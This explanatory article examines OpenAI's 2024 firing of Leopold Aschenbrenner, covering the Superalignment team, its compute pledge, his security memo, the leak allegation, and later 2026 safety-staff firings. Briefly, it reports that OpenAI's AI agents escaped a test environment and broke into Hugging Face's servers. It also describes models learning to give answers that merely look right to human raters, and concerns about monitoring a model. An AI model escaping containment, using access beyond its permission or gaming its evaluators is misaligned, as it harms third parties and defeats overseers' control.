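# Leopold Aschenbrenner's Dismissal from OpenAI and the Origins of Situational Awareness

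## The Superalignment team and how Aschenbrenner came to it

In April 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher in his early twenties on the team it had created to find ways of controlling AI far smarter than people. OpenAI told its employees that he had leaked information. Aschenbrenner says the "leak" was a planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He says he was fired rather than just warned because of an earlier memo about how easily foreign spies could steal OpenAI's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. OpenAI denies that it fired him for raising security concerns.

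The Information, a technology outlet, first reported the dismissal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, its reporters described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Five months earlier, Sutskever had helped remove the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a few days. Sutskever also led the team Aschenbrenner worked on.

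### What the team was for

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. The team focused on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. OpenAI's goal as a company is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) explains in a footnote that OpenAI chose the harder target because it was so unsure how fast the technology would move. The company thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction.

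The case for a new team rested on a weakness in the method OpenAI used to make its models behave. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training shifts the model towards answers that people rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. In a June 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Aschenbrenner gave the example of a model that produces a million lines of complicated code. The rater has no idea what the code does and can rate only how good it looks, so training on such ratings may teach a model to produce answers that look right, whether or not they are.

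OpenAI planned to have AI do most of the work of alignment, which means getting AI systems to follow human intentions. The team would first build an automated alignment researcher, an AI roughly as good at this work as a person, and then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align systems more capable than itself. So that it could trust the automated researcher, the team planned to have AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems, and to study how models apply what they learn on tasks people can check to tasks people can't. It would search automatically for bad behaviour and for suspicious structure inside the model. It would also deliberately train some models to be misaligned, to see whether its tests caught them. In December 2023 the team published one experiment along these lines, in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence.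 Aschenbrenner was a co-author.

OpenAI gave the project four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, said in a podcast episode from the same month, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), that the goal was to solve the problem by mid-2027.

### The promise of 20%

A plan like this needs compute, or computing power, which mostly means access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. In the July announcement OpenAI promised to put "20% of the compute we've secured to date" into work on aligning superintelligence, spread over four years. The pledge covered a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, with a deadline of mid-2027, so it would shrink as a share of the total as the company bought more chips. The new team was the main research bet, but other teams were expected to contribute. People often remember the pledge as a fifth of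 everything OpenAI had, every year, for one team.

Even on the narrow reading, the team seems to have received very little. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to about six anonymous sources who knew the team's work. They agreed that the team never got anything close to 20% of the July 2023 compute. Its compute came from the ordinary quarterly budget, and when it asked for extra GPU time between budgets, managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. One source told Kahn that OpenAI never settled how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of it in the last.

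In April 2026 the New Yorker published a long investigation of OpenAI. Tech Brew's summary of it puts the team's share of compute at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. That figure matches the slowest schedule Kahn's source had described, so it doesn't by itself prove that OpenAI broke its promise. The refusals are harder to reconcile with a plan to provide more compute later, and the team no longer existed to receive the rest.

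Tech Brew reports no response from OpenAI to the 1% to 2% figure, and the company did not respond to Kahn in 2024 either. The closest it came to a reply was a letter in the summer of 2024 to five senators, who had asked what share of its computing was going to safety research in a letter posted on Senator Brian Schatz's website. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise of 20% of its computing for safety-related research over several years, NDTV reported. OpenAI added that it had always meant the commitment for safety work across the company, not for one team.

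That is about half right. OpenAI did write in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute, but it also wrote that the superalignment work was in addition to its existing efforts to make current models safe. Counting those efforts towards the 20% is a very loose reading of the original promise.

Aschenbrenner told Patel that reasonable people could argue about how much compute the team deserved. But he objected that OpenAI had made a public promise, recruited people with it, and then decided not to keep it.

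### From Columbia to OpenAI

Aschenbrenner was one of the team's early members. He comes from Germany, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated first in his class at 19. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, adds that he won a grant from the economist Tyler Cowen at 17 and co-founded Columbia's chapter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money and people into AI safety. Aschenbrenner mentions on his website that he did research on economic growth at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. He and the economist Philip Trammell wrote a paper on how growth affects existential risk, the danger of catastrophes that humanity would not recover from.

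In February 2022 he joined the FTX Future Fund, a small team that gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The exchange collapsed that November, and the money turned out to have come from customers' accounts. Goldman notes that there is no evidence that anyone at the Future Fund knew. Aschenbrenner told Patel that he had worked 70-hour weeks for almost a year and saw it all disappear in a day. He had already fallen out with Bankman-Fried over grants for biosecurity (protection against dangerous pathogens) that he thought were poor value, and he said he learned from the episode to stop excusing how successful chief executives behave. He said this two months after OpenAI fired him, so some of it may be hindsight.

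Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023. The month matters because *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, dates a break-in to OpenAI's internal messaging system to April 2023, and his story of the security memo depends on a security incident some weeks after he wrote it. The wiki and Goldman give only the year he joined. OpenAI listed him as a contributor to the announcement of 5 July 2023, so he had arrived by then. He also told Patel that he was "right before my cliff" when he lost the job. A cliff is the date on which a new employee's first shares become their own, usually a year after starting. If OpenAI followed the usual practice, he started between April and the beginning of July 2023, and he may well not have been on the staff when the break-in happened.

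Colleagues remember Aschenbrenner in different ways. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at OpenAI, had a scheme for marking ChatGPT's output to make it recognisable, but it made no progress until Aschenbrenner began pushing for it on his own initiative. Others found him abrasive, and a current OpenAI researcher told Goldman that his readiness to annoy senior people was alarming. Aschenbrenner concedes some of this. He also recalls that OpenAI promoted him a few months before firing him, and that Sutskever wrote in support that the company was lucky to have him. OpenAI has not published the review.

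### The nonprofit board and November 2023

Between Aschenbrenner's arrival and his dismissal, OpenAI went through a crisis that split its leadership. The crisis started with the company's odd structure. OpenAI was founded in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit business beneath it to raise money from investors, chiefly Microsoft. The nonprofit's board controlled both. Its duty was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and it could dismiss the chief executive if he stopped serving that mission, however well the business was doing. Tasha McCauley, a board member from 2018 to 2023, testified that the structure was meant to resist pressure from investors but depended on management keeping the board informed. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported her testimony from the trial of a lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk, who accused Altman and the company of abandoning the nonprofit purpose.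 When Aschenbrenner took his security memo directly to the board, he was raising his concerns with the people whose job was to oversee his bosses.

On 17 November 2023 the board fired Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it (Fortune, 2023). Sutskever, a board member, voted for the removal. He has since explained his part under oath, in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit on 1 October 2025 and in court on 11 May 2026. At the independent directors' request, he had compiled a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure* reports that he sent it by disappearing email because he feared a leak, and that he recommended dismissal. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he confirmed in court that he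 had been considering this step for at least a year. He admitted in the deposition that most of the screenshots he used as evidence came from Murati and that he had not checked her claims with the other people involved. He also called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

He had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way. Instead, most of them signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, counted more than 500 signatures out of about 700 employees by Monday, 20 November. Sutskever, who also signed, said that day that he deeply regretted his part. In 2026 he testified that he had signed to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and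 trustworthy businessperson’*. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever, McCauley and a third director, Helen Toner, left the board. At the trial Altman rejected the charge of dishonesty. The jury did not decide whether it was true, because it found that Musk had sued too late (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Aschenbrenner did not sign the letter calling for Altman's return, though he says he was pressured to. By that Monday he thought the board probably should resign, since the employees no longer trusted it, but he objected that the letter did not ask for an independent board to replace it. He recalls Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, as one of the two most senior people who also did not sign. Altman returned to a company where the team's other head had voted to fire him.

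### The end of the team

Sutskever never went back to work at OpenAI. Some reports said he led the team remotely, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to its work after November, and that without him nobody on the team had the standing to win arguments over compute. Five of them said the compute shortage got worse after the crisis. One disagreed, saying the team had been short from the beginning, which would make the shortage weak evidence of retaliation.

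On 14 May 2024 Sutskever announced that he was leaving (Fortune, 2024). In a warm statement, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial". In the deposition he attributed the decision to "a big new vision" that suited a new company better; he went on to found Safe Superintelligence. Leike resigned within hours. Kahn dates the resignation to Friday 17 May, but *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) was already quoting Leike's notice, "I resigned", on the 15th. Leike gave his reasons on the Friday, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had at times been struggling for compute.

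OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. (According to The Mendocino Voice, Rosie Campbell, who worked on a different safety team, testified that this happened at the end of 2024. OpenAI was closing her own team at that point, and the reports from May are more reliable.) Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, publicly thanked Leike and described an approach to safety that relied on rigorous testing and learning from each new model. The Superalignment team had lasted ten months, and Aschenbrenner had been gone for about a month when it ended.

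## Aschenbrenner's account of why he was fired

For about two months after the dismissal, the public knew only that OpenAI had accused Aschenbrenner of leaking. Woo and Palazzolo, who broke the story for The Information, cited one person with knowledge of the matter and could not establish what he was accused of leaking. They also reported that OpenAI had fired a second researcher for alleged leaking, Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team.

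Aschenbrenner gave his side on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He and Patel recorded the conversation about a week after Sutskever and Leike resigned, and Patel published it in June 2024. Aschenbrenner described two documents from 2023: a memo on OpenAI's security, which he gave to members of the board, and a set of ideas on preparing for AGI, which he sent to people outside the company. By his account, OpenAI called only the second one a leak. When Patel assumed during the interview that OpenAI considered the memo part of the leak too, Aschenbrenner corrected him.

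### The security memo

The memo argued that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods behind its models. Aschenbrenner first showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of OpenAI's leaders, and he says most of them called it helpful.

A few weeks later, after what he calls a major security incident, he gave the memo to a couple of board members. He doesn't describe the incident. A footnote to the transcript retracts an earlier link, stating that the linked item was not the incident he meant. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times story syndicated in The Star, connected the memo with a 2023 breach. In a statement quoted by CryptoSlate, OpenAI said the breach happened before he joined.

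Aschenbrenner says OpenAI's leaders made it very clear within days that they were unhappy. He gathered that the board had been hassling them about security. Human resources then gave him a formal warning for sharing the memo with the board. He recalls the HR representative telling him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive.

Patel offered the defence that an employee who writes to the board has gone outside the chain of command. By Aschenbrenner's account, he had used the chain of command first, and some of the leaders had the memo weeks before any director saw it. He doesn't say which directors received it or whether they did so before or after the board crisis. If the old board received it shortly before removing Altman, his allies would have had more reason to see it as disloyal.

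The memo was part of a longer argument about security. Aschenbrenner says that he raised the issue repeatedly and that managers would tell him it was the company's top priority, but that when basic measures required serious resources or trade-offs, the company always put something else first. He saw the same pattern in how the company handled its computing pledge.

### The brainstorming document

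Aschenbrenner wrote the second document a couple of months after OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, so around September 2023. He says he spent a day on it. It contained his ideas on the preparedness, safety and security measures needed on the path to AGI, and he shared it with three outside researchers for comments. He used a Google Doc and his OpenAI email address, which he offers as evidence that he wasn't hiding anything.

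He says he checked the text for sensitive material before sharing it. The internal version mentioned a future cluster, a large group of chips for training AI, and he removed that mention from the copy he shared outside the company. A link to some internal slides stayed in, but the three readers couldn't open it.

Aschenbrenner said that sharing safety ideas in this way was "totally normal" at OpenAI at the time. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, similarly wrote that June, while criticising an open letter on whistleblowing, that staff had always been free to worry about AGI in public, with the leaders' support, as long as they did not share confidential information. If that is right, the accusation depends on whether anything in the document was confidential.

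Aschenbrenner says that when he pressed OpenAI on what was confidential, the company named a single line, which mentioned "planning for AGI by 2027-2028" and the failure to set timelines for preparedness. He argues that the planning date was already public because the Superalignment team's four-year goal ran to mid-2027. He adds that Altman said similar things in public all the time and that Leike had mentioned it on a podcast a couple of weeks before.

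A podcast from the spring of 2024 can't show what was public in the autumn of 2023, but he had better evidence available. OpenAI had written in its July announcement that superintelligence "could arrive this decade". Later that month Leike explained the schedule on AXRP. To meet the deadline, Leike said, the team would want to have mostly finished its automated alignment researcher within three years, provided that models were capable enough by then. An AI that could do that job would be at least close to AGI. Anyone who listened to that episode knew that part of OpenAI was making plans around such a system for 2026 or 2027. (Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* traces the four-year goal to a "Preparedness document", but it comes from the Superalignment announcement.)

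The rebuttal has limits, though. Leike presented four years as a realistic planning period for the team, urgent enough in case progress was fast, and he said progress might be slower or faster. This was one team's working assumption. An outsider would have learned somewhat more from a statement that OpenAI as a whole was planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. The second half of the line may be more awkward, because it reads like a complaint that the company was planning for AGI without setting any dates for being ready. The July announcement didn't reveal that, and Aschenbrenner's answer doesn't address it. Even so, it's hard to see what a competitor could have done with the information.

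### The lawyer's interview and the dismissal

Aschenbrenner says that in April 2024 OpenAI pulled him aside for a talk with a lawyer that quickly became adversarial. The lawyer asked for his views on AI progress and AGI, how much security AGI needed, and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing during the board crisis. OpenAI then spoke to a couple of his colleagues and fired him. He says it found the leak by going through all his digital files from his time there.

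If Aschenbrenner has the order of events right, that order is the best evidence that the leak was a pretext. A company investigating a leak would normally start with the leak, but by his account OpenAI started with his opinions and loyalties, and found an offence by reading everything he had written. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, called this a fishing expedition. He argued that if the document was the worst thing OpenAI could find, Aschenbrenner had been far more careful than the typical employee of an AI lab. He also warned readers that they were hearing only one side and could not know what was missing.

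Aschenbrenner doesn't say what prompted the interview. Izmailov's dismissal for alleged leaking, which became public in the same report, is at least as consistent with a general search for leakers as with a campaign against Aschenbrenner. The investigators also seem to have asked Aschenbrenner about outside contacts at some point, because one of their lesser allegations concerned his answer.

One allegation was that he had been unforthcoming. He says he remembered discussing the ideas with outside researchers, but not at first which of them had received the document, because it had mattered little to him and was more than six months old by then. The other allegation was that he engaged on policy in a way the company didn't like. OpenAI cited his conversations with a couple of outside researchers, one of them at a think tank, about his view that AGI would become a government project. It also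 cited a private message he had sent on the subject to a friendly colleague five or six months earlier. He replies that he was discussing this view with many people in the field and thought doing so was well within OpenAI's norms.

He has since told the story to a few dozen former colleagues, and says they all found it insane. Mowshowitz took this as confirmation that such conversations were normal at OpenAI, which is more than Aschenbrenner claimed. The colleagues were also reacting to his version of events.

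His most serious claim is that OpenAI, when it fired him, told him the security memo was "the reason this is a firing and not a warning". Patel asked whether that meant sharing the memo with the board. Aschenbrenner said it meant the warning he had received for it, and he repeated this when Patel raised it again. Transformer's article opens with a simpler version, in which OpenAI told him it had fired him for raising security concerns with the board.

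By Aschenbrenner's account, OpenAI fired him over the brainstorming document because it had already warned him about the memo. Employers often punish a second offence more heavily, so this could be ordinary discipline. But if his account is right, his first offence was telling directors that the company's secrets were poorly protected, and without that memo he would have received only a warning for the document. Goldman notes that OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to his departure.

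### What he concedes

Aschenbrenner acknowledged that he "ruffled some feathers", was probably annoying about security at times, and could have been more diplomatic and politically astute. Later in the interview he called himself "a bit of a speech deontologist", meaning he thinks it is right to say what he believes regardless of the consequences. His friends sometimes tell him to pay more attention to the consequences.

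He had also annoyed the leadership by pressing it to keep its public commitments and by asking whether building core AGI infrastructure with authoritarian governments was consistent with OpenAI's mission and the national interest. His refusal to sign the employee letter had put him in a small minority. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) counted 747 signatures from 770 employees by the end of Monday, 20 November, leaving 23 who had not signed. Besides Leike, the most senior non-signer he recalls was Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. Both had left the company by the time he spoke.

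His objection that the letter did not call for an independent board is only partly fair. The text in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* demands "two new lead independent directors" and suggests two names. It doesn't require the rest of the board to be independent, so his objection holds if he meant the board as a whole. He does not say that OpenAI fired him for not signing the letter. The link between the letter and his firing comes from the lawyer's questions about the board crisis.

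Aschenbrenner accepts that OpenAI had no obligation to keep him. He arrived enthusiastic, but over time he and the company came to disagree about important things. He says his managers could reasonably have told him that they were taking a different direction, no longer trusted him to follow the company line, and wanted to part ways. He thinks that could have been amicable. So he objects much more to the accusation of leaking and the punishment for the memo than to losing the job.

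### The equity he turned down

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner just before his equity was due to start vesting, so he had no right to any of it. He says the company still offered him the equity, worth close to $1 million, if he signed an exit agreement. He refused, telling Patel that "freedom is priceless".

The journalist Kelsey Piper had seen the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing staff. In a passage that Willison reproduces, she wrote that it barred them for life from criticising the company and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in the same month, also refused, although he said OpenAI's paperwork gave him 60 days to sign or lose his equity.

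Kokotajlo stood to lose pay he had already earned, but Aschenbrenner's equity wasn't yet his, so OpenAI was offering him something new in return for his signature. Aschenbrenner made the same distinction himself, calling it "pretty rough" to make earned equity depend on a non-disclosure agreement but saying a severance deal might be different. Mowshowitz suspected that OpenAI had timed the firing to gain this leverage over Aschenbrenner. The only evidence for that is the date of the firing, and Aschenbrenner doesn't allege it.

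Patel asked whether someone who had signed could have given the same interview. Aschenbrenner said, "Quite possibly not," but that he didn't know. He also said freedom and independence were one reason for starting an investment firm, because most people who understood AI well worked in places where they couldn't speak openly about it.

### The order of events

Aschenbrenner gives only the year for the security memo, so the first three entries below could belong before or after the 2023 entries that follow them.

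| Date | Event, by his account |
|---|---|
| 2023, undated | He writes the security memo and shows it to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders |
| Undated, a few weeks later | After a major security incident, he gives the memo to a couple of board members |
| Undated, from days later | Leaders object, and human resources gives him a formal warning |
| 5 July 2023 | OpenAI announces the Superalignment team and its four-year goal |
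| About September 2023 | He writes the brainstorming document, which he shares with three outside researchers |
| About October or November 2023 | He sends the private message about AGI and government that OpenAI later cites |
| 20 November 2023 | The employee letter circulates, and he does not sign it |
| Undated, a few months before the firing | OpenAI promotes him |
| April 2024 | A lawyer questions him, OpenAI searches his files and fires him |
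| Undated, after the firing | He turns down the equity |
| June 2024 | Patel publishes the interview |

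## OpenAI's account, and where the two conflict

OpenAI has said very little publicly about why it fired Aschenbrenner. The details of the leaking charge, including which document it concerned and which line OpenAI objected to, all come from him. The company's side consists of an accusation that one unnamed person relayed to the press in April 2024 and a few sentences that a spokesperson gave the New York Times that July.

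### What OpenAI has said

When The Information broke the news, it counted the dismissals of Aschenbrenner and Izmailov among the first staffing changes to surface since Altman returned to the board in March 2024. A board-led investigation had just cleared Altman over his conduct before the November crisis. The Decoder suggested the leak concerned Q*, an OpenAI project on reasoning, because it was the only recent major leak and seemed to fit the two men's work. Morris (2024), in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*, wrote that Aschenbrenner had allegedly leaked to journalists. Neither version matches the charge Aschenbrenner describes. Outsiders also don't know what Izmailov was supposed to have leaked, so they can't tell whether OpenAI held both men to the same standard.

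The July statement came from Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, and appears most fully in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's syndicated copy of the Times story, *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). Bourgeois said that OpenAI appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She said the company shared his commitment to safe AGI but disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. Her last sentence, which the copy in The Star omits, applies that disagreement to his descriptions of OpenAI's security, and "notably this incident, which we addressed and shared with our board before he joined".

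Bourgeois did not mention the brainstorming document, the formal warning or the fact that the security memo went to directors. She also did not say why he was fired.

### The case for the company

An employer can keep its internal plans confidential without having to prove that each line would help a competitor. By his own account, Aschenbrenner decided for himself what was sensitive in the brainstorming document before sending it out. He removed one detail, so he knew the internal version contained things outsiders shouldn't see, and a careful review would also have caught the link to internal slides.

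He also had a formal warning for sharing an internal document with people his managers thought should not have had it. If the warning came before he shared the brainstorming document, he had good reason to ask permission first. When investigators asked who had received the brainstorming document, he could not immediately tell them. His explanation is plausible, but a company investigating a leak would reasonably find that answer worrying.

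Aschenbrenner's own argument about security also supports OpenAI's side. He had warned the company that its secrets were badly protected, and one obvious response would have been to stop employees from deciding for themselves which internal documents to send out.

Some of the colleagues who spoke to Goldman remembered Aschenbrenner as politically clumsy and sometimes arrogant. Several researchers also said that at a holiday party he told Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, how many GPUs OpenAI had. Two people said they overheard it. Wang and Aschenbrenner both denied through spokespeople that the exchange took place, and Aschenbrenner's representative called the account "entirely false". Goldman reports that the alleged remark had nothing to do with the firing.

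Aschenbrenner's conduct is the weakest part of OpenAI's case for firing him. The company had promoted him a few months earlier, when his managers presumably already knew how he behaved in meetings. The unauthorised sharing is a stronger argument and could justify discipline. It's harder to see why it justified dismissal without the earlier warning, and the two accounts conflict most directly over that warning.

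### Did the memo cause the firing?

Bourgeois denied that Aschenbrenner's concerns led to his departure. Aschenbrenner's claim, however, is about the warning he received after taking the concerns in his memo to the board. He says that warning is why he was later dismissed rather than warned again.

Both statements could be true. OpenAI might have had no objection to his views on security, punished him for taking them to directors, and then counted that punishment against him when it found the brainstorming document. But Bourgeois's denial would still be misleading. If Aschenbrenner is right, he would have kept his job had he never given the memo to the board, and most people who read the denial would conclude that he would have been fired anyway.

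Aschenbrenner's account of the warning also makes it harder to separate his concerns from the way he raised them. If the HR representative did call his worry about Chinese espionage racist, then at least one person involved in the warning objected to what the memo said as well as to who received it.

Goldman, citing news reports, describes a broader denial than the one in the Times. In that version, OpenAI said that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised internally, including to the board, did not lead to his departure, and it disputed his claims about the circumstances. If this reflects what OpenAI said, its account is much harder to reconcile with his. The company would have to argue that going to the board played no part in his firing, even though the warning he received for doing so did.

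Some summaries overstate Aschenbrenner's claim too. Goldman writes that Aschenbrenner presented the memo as the real reason for his dismissal, but on the Dwarkesh Podcast he called it "a major reason" and said the leaking allegation was OpenAI's main claim.

The written warning and OpenAI's notes from the dismissal meeting would probably settle the matter. The warning should state what he had done wrong, and the notes should show how much it contributed to his firing in April. When Goldman published her profile 18 months after the firing, she still had to rely on his podcast interview and a spokesperson's denial on this question.

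### Which security incident did he mean?

The Times identified the "major security incident" that sent Aschenbrenner to the board as a breach in early 2023, when a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about its technology from an employee discussion forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. According to two people who spoke to the Times, executives told the staff at a meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board. (Kris Yotam's wiki, which dates the break-in itself to April, seems to have used the date of the meeting.)

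The executives decided against telling the public because the hacker had not stolen any information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI either. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and so did not consider the breach a threat to national security. Some employees worried that China could steal the technology in the same way. Aschenbrenner's memo expressed the same fear, so it is tempting to connect the memo to this breach.

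Aschenbrenner places the incident a few weeks after he wrote the memo at OpenAI, but OpenAI says it had dealt with the early-2023 breach before he joined. If both are right, the breach can't be the incident he meant. The Times story, as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser printed it, cites its two sources for the facts of the breach but gives no source for the link to Aschenbrenner's memo.

The simplest explanation is that the Times matched his remark to the wrong event. The footnote to the podcast transcript supports this a little, since it shows that someone had already linked the remark to the wrong item, but it doesn't identify that item, so it can't rule out the early-2023 breach by itself. Aschenbrenner could also have misremembered the order. He was describing events from the previous year, and he might have learned about the breach only after he arrived.

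The strength of OpenAI's reply depends on which incident Aschenbrenner meant. If he meant the early-2023 breach, Bourgeois had a strong response, because the board already knew about it and he wasn't at OpenAI when it happened. If he meant a different incident, her response doesn't address his claim, and OpenAI had another serious security failure that it has not described publicly.

In either case, the memo's date and Aschenbrenner's start date would show whether the early-2023 breach could be the incident in question. He could settle this faster by naming the incident, but he may still owe OpenAI confidentiality about it even though he refused the exit agreement.

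### Was the document confidential, and was sharing it normal?

Aschenbrenner argues in his defence that the planning date was already public. But company confidentiality rules often cover internal material by default, even if an outsider could work it out from interviews. Under such a rule, a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028 could be confidential even if Altman had been hinting at similar dates for months.

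So OpenAI's usual practice on sharing drafts matters more than the line itself. If researchers regularly sent drafts to outsiders and their managers knew, OpenAI punished Aschenbrenner for something it let others do. He says such sharing happened all the time. Achiam's comment that staff were free to worry about AGI in public gives him some support, but talking about AGI is different from sending out a document adapted from an internal one. Bourgeois's statement doesn't address whether such sharing was common.

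The confidentiality policy from autumn 2023 would help resolve the conflict, along with examples of what other researchers shared and how OpenAI responded. The document Aschenbrenner shared would show whether the line he quotes was really the most sensitive thing in it. He says three people outside OpenAI have read it, so the company isn't the only possible source, but he did not name them on the podcast.

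### Was loyalty a motive?

The evidence for this comes mostly from the lawyer's interview. Some of the questions Aschenbrenner recalls have an innocent explanation, because his views on AGI, security and the role of government were the subject of his memo, his brainstorming document and the policy conversations that OpenAI complained about. The questions about the team's loyalty and his actions during the board crisis are much harder to explain that way.

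The timing also suggests that the dismissal may have been political. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Sutskever and had not signed the letter for Altman's return, and OpenAI fired him within weeks of Altman regaining his board seat. Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI was treating anything short of blind loyalty as a threat. The Times reported that Aschenbrenner considered the dismissal politically motivated.

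There are reasons to doubt that OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner for not signing the letter. Leike had not signed it either, and he was still running the team when he resigned in May. Aschenbrenner's promotion would also be evidence against a grudge if it came after the board crisis. But he dates it only to a few months before April, and Sutskever, who wrote in support of it, stopped working at OpenAI in November, so the decision may have been under way before the crisis began. The Decoder also mentioned Aschenbrenner's ties to effective altruism, but said nobody knew whether they had anything to do with the firing.

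If Aschenbrenner has accurately reported the questions he was asked, OpenAI probably had doubts about his loyalty. It is unclear whether those doubts decided the outcome. The best evidence would be the lawyer's notes and instructions, but a company would normally treat both as legally privileged. Messages between the executives who approved the dismissal would be nearly as good. They are most likely to become public through litigation like Musk's lawsuit, which has already made public sworn testimony about the board crisis.

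### The dismissals of October 2026

Two and a half years later, OpenAI had a similar dispute with three other members of its safety staff, whose dismissal became public on 1 October. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team.

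OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that there was a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but gave no specifics. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

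The three tell it differently. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and that the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking to The Information concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model, and wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, much as Aschenbrenner says he did.

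In both cases OpenAI made a general accusation about information and denied that safety concerns were the reason, and the details came from the people it had fired. But the facts differ in important ways. OpenAI had brought METR in itself, whereas Aschenbrenner chose his own readers, and the accusation against Wang is about access to an inbox. The later case makes it easier to suspect a pattern, but it doesn't show why OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in 2024.

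### Would California law protect him now?

Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research organisation LawAI, commented on the 2026 firings before the three employees had given their side. In a post quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), he explained that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or people inside their own company. It does not protect those who go to private third parties or the press, and Bullock thought it probably shouldn't. Aschenbrenner went to people both inside and outside the company, giving directors the security memo and outsiders the brainstorming document.

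In 2023, it would have been difficult for Aschenbrenner to claim whistleblower protection even for the memo. California's general whistleblower law covered employees who reasonably believed they were reporting a violation of the law, and weak defences against foreign spies were not obviously illegal. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, added protections for some employees of companies that develop the most advanced AI models. Whether it would cover a memo like Aschenbrenner's would depend on the employee's role, who received the memo and what it reported.

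SB 53 protects only a "covered employee". Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) defines the term as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, so a Superalignment researcher like Aschenbrenner would have a reasonable claim to be covered. OpenAI could answer that he worked on controlling future systems and that security was other people's responsibility.

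The directors would probably qualify as recipients of protected reports. The law protects reports to the state Attorney General, to federal authorities, to "a person with authority over the covered employee", and to certain colleagues who can investigate or fix the problem. The law's summary doesn't name directors, but OpenAI's board could dismiss the chief executive, so it is hard to argue that its members had no authority over a researcher. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give officers and directors quarterly summaries of the reports. An employee with the same worry today should therefore be able to get it to the board without approaching directors personally.

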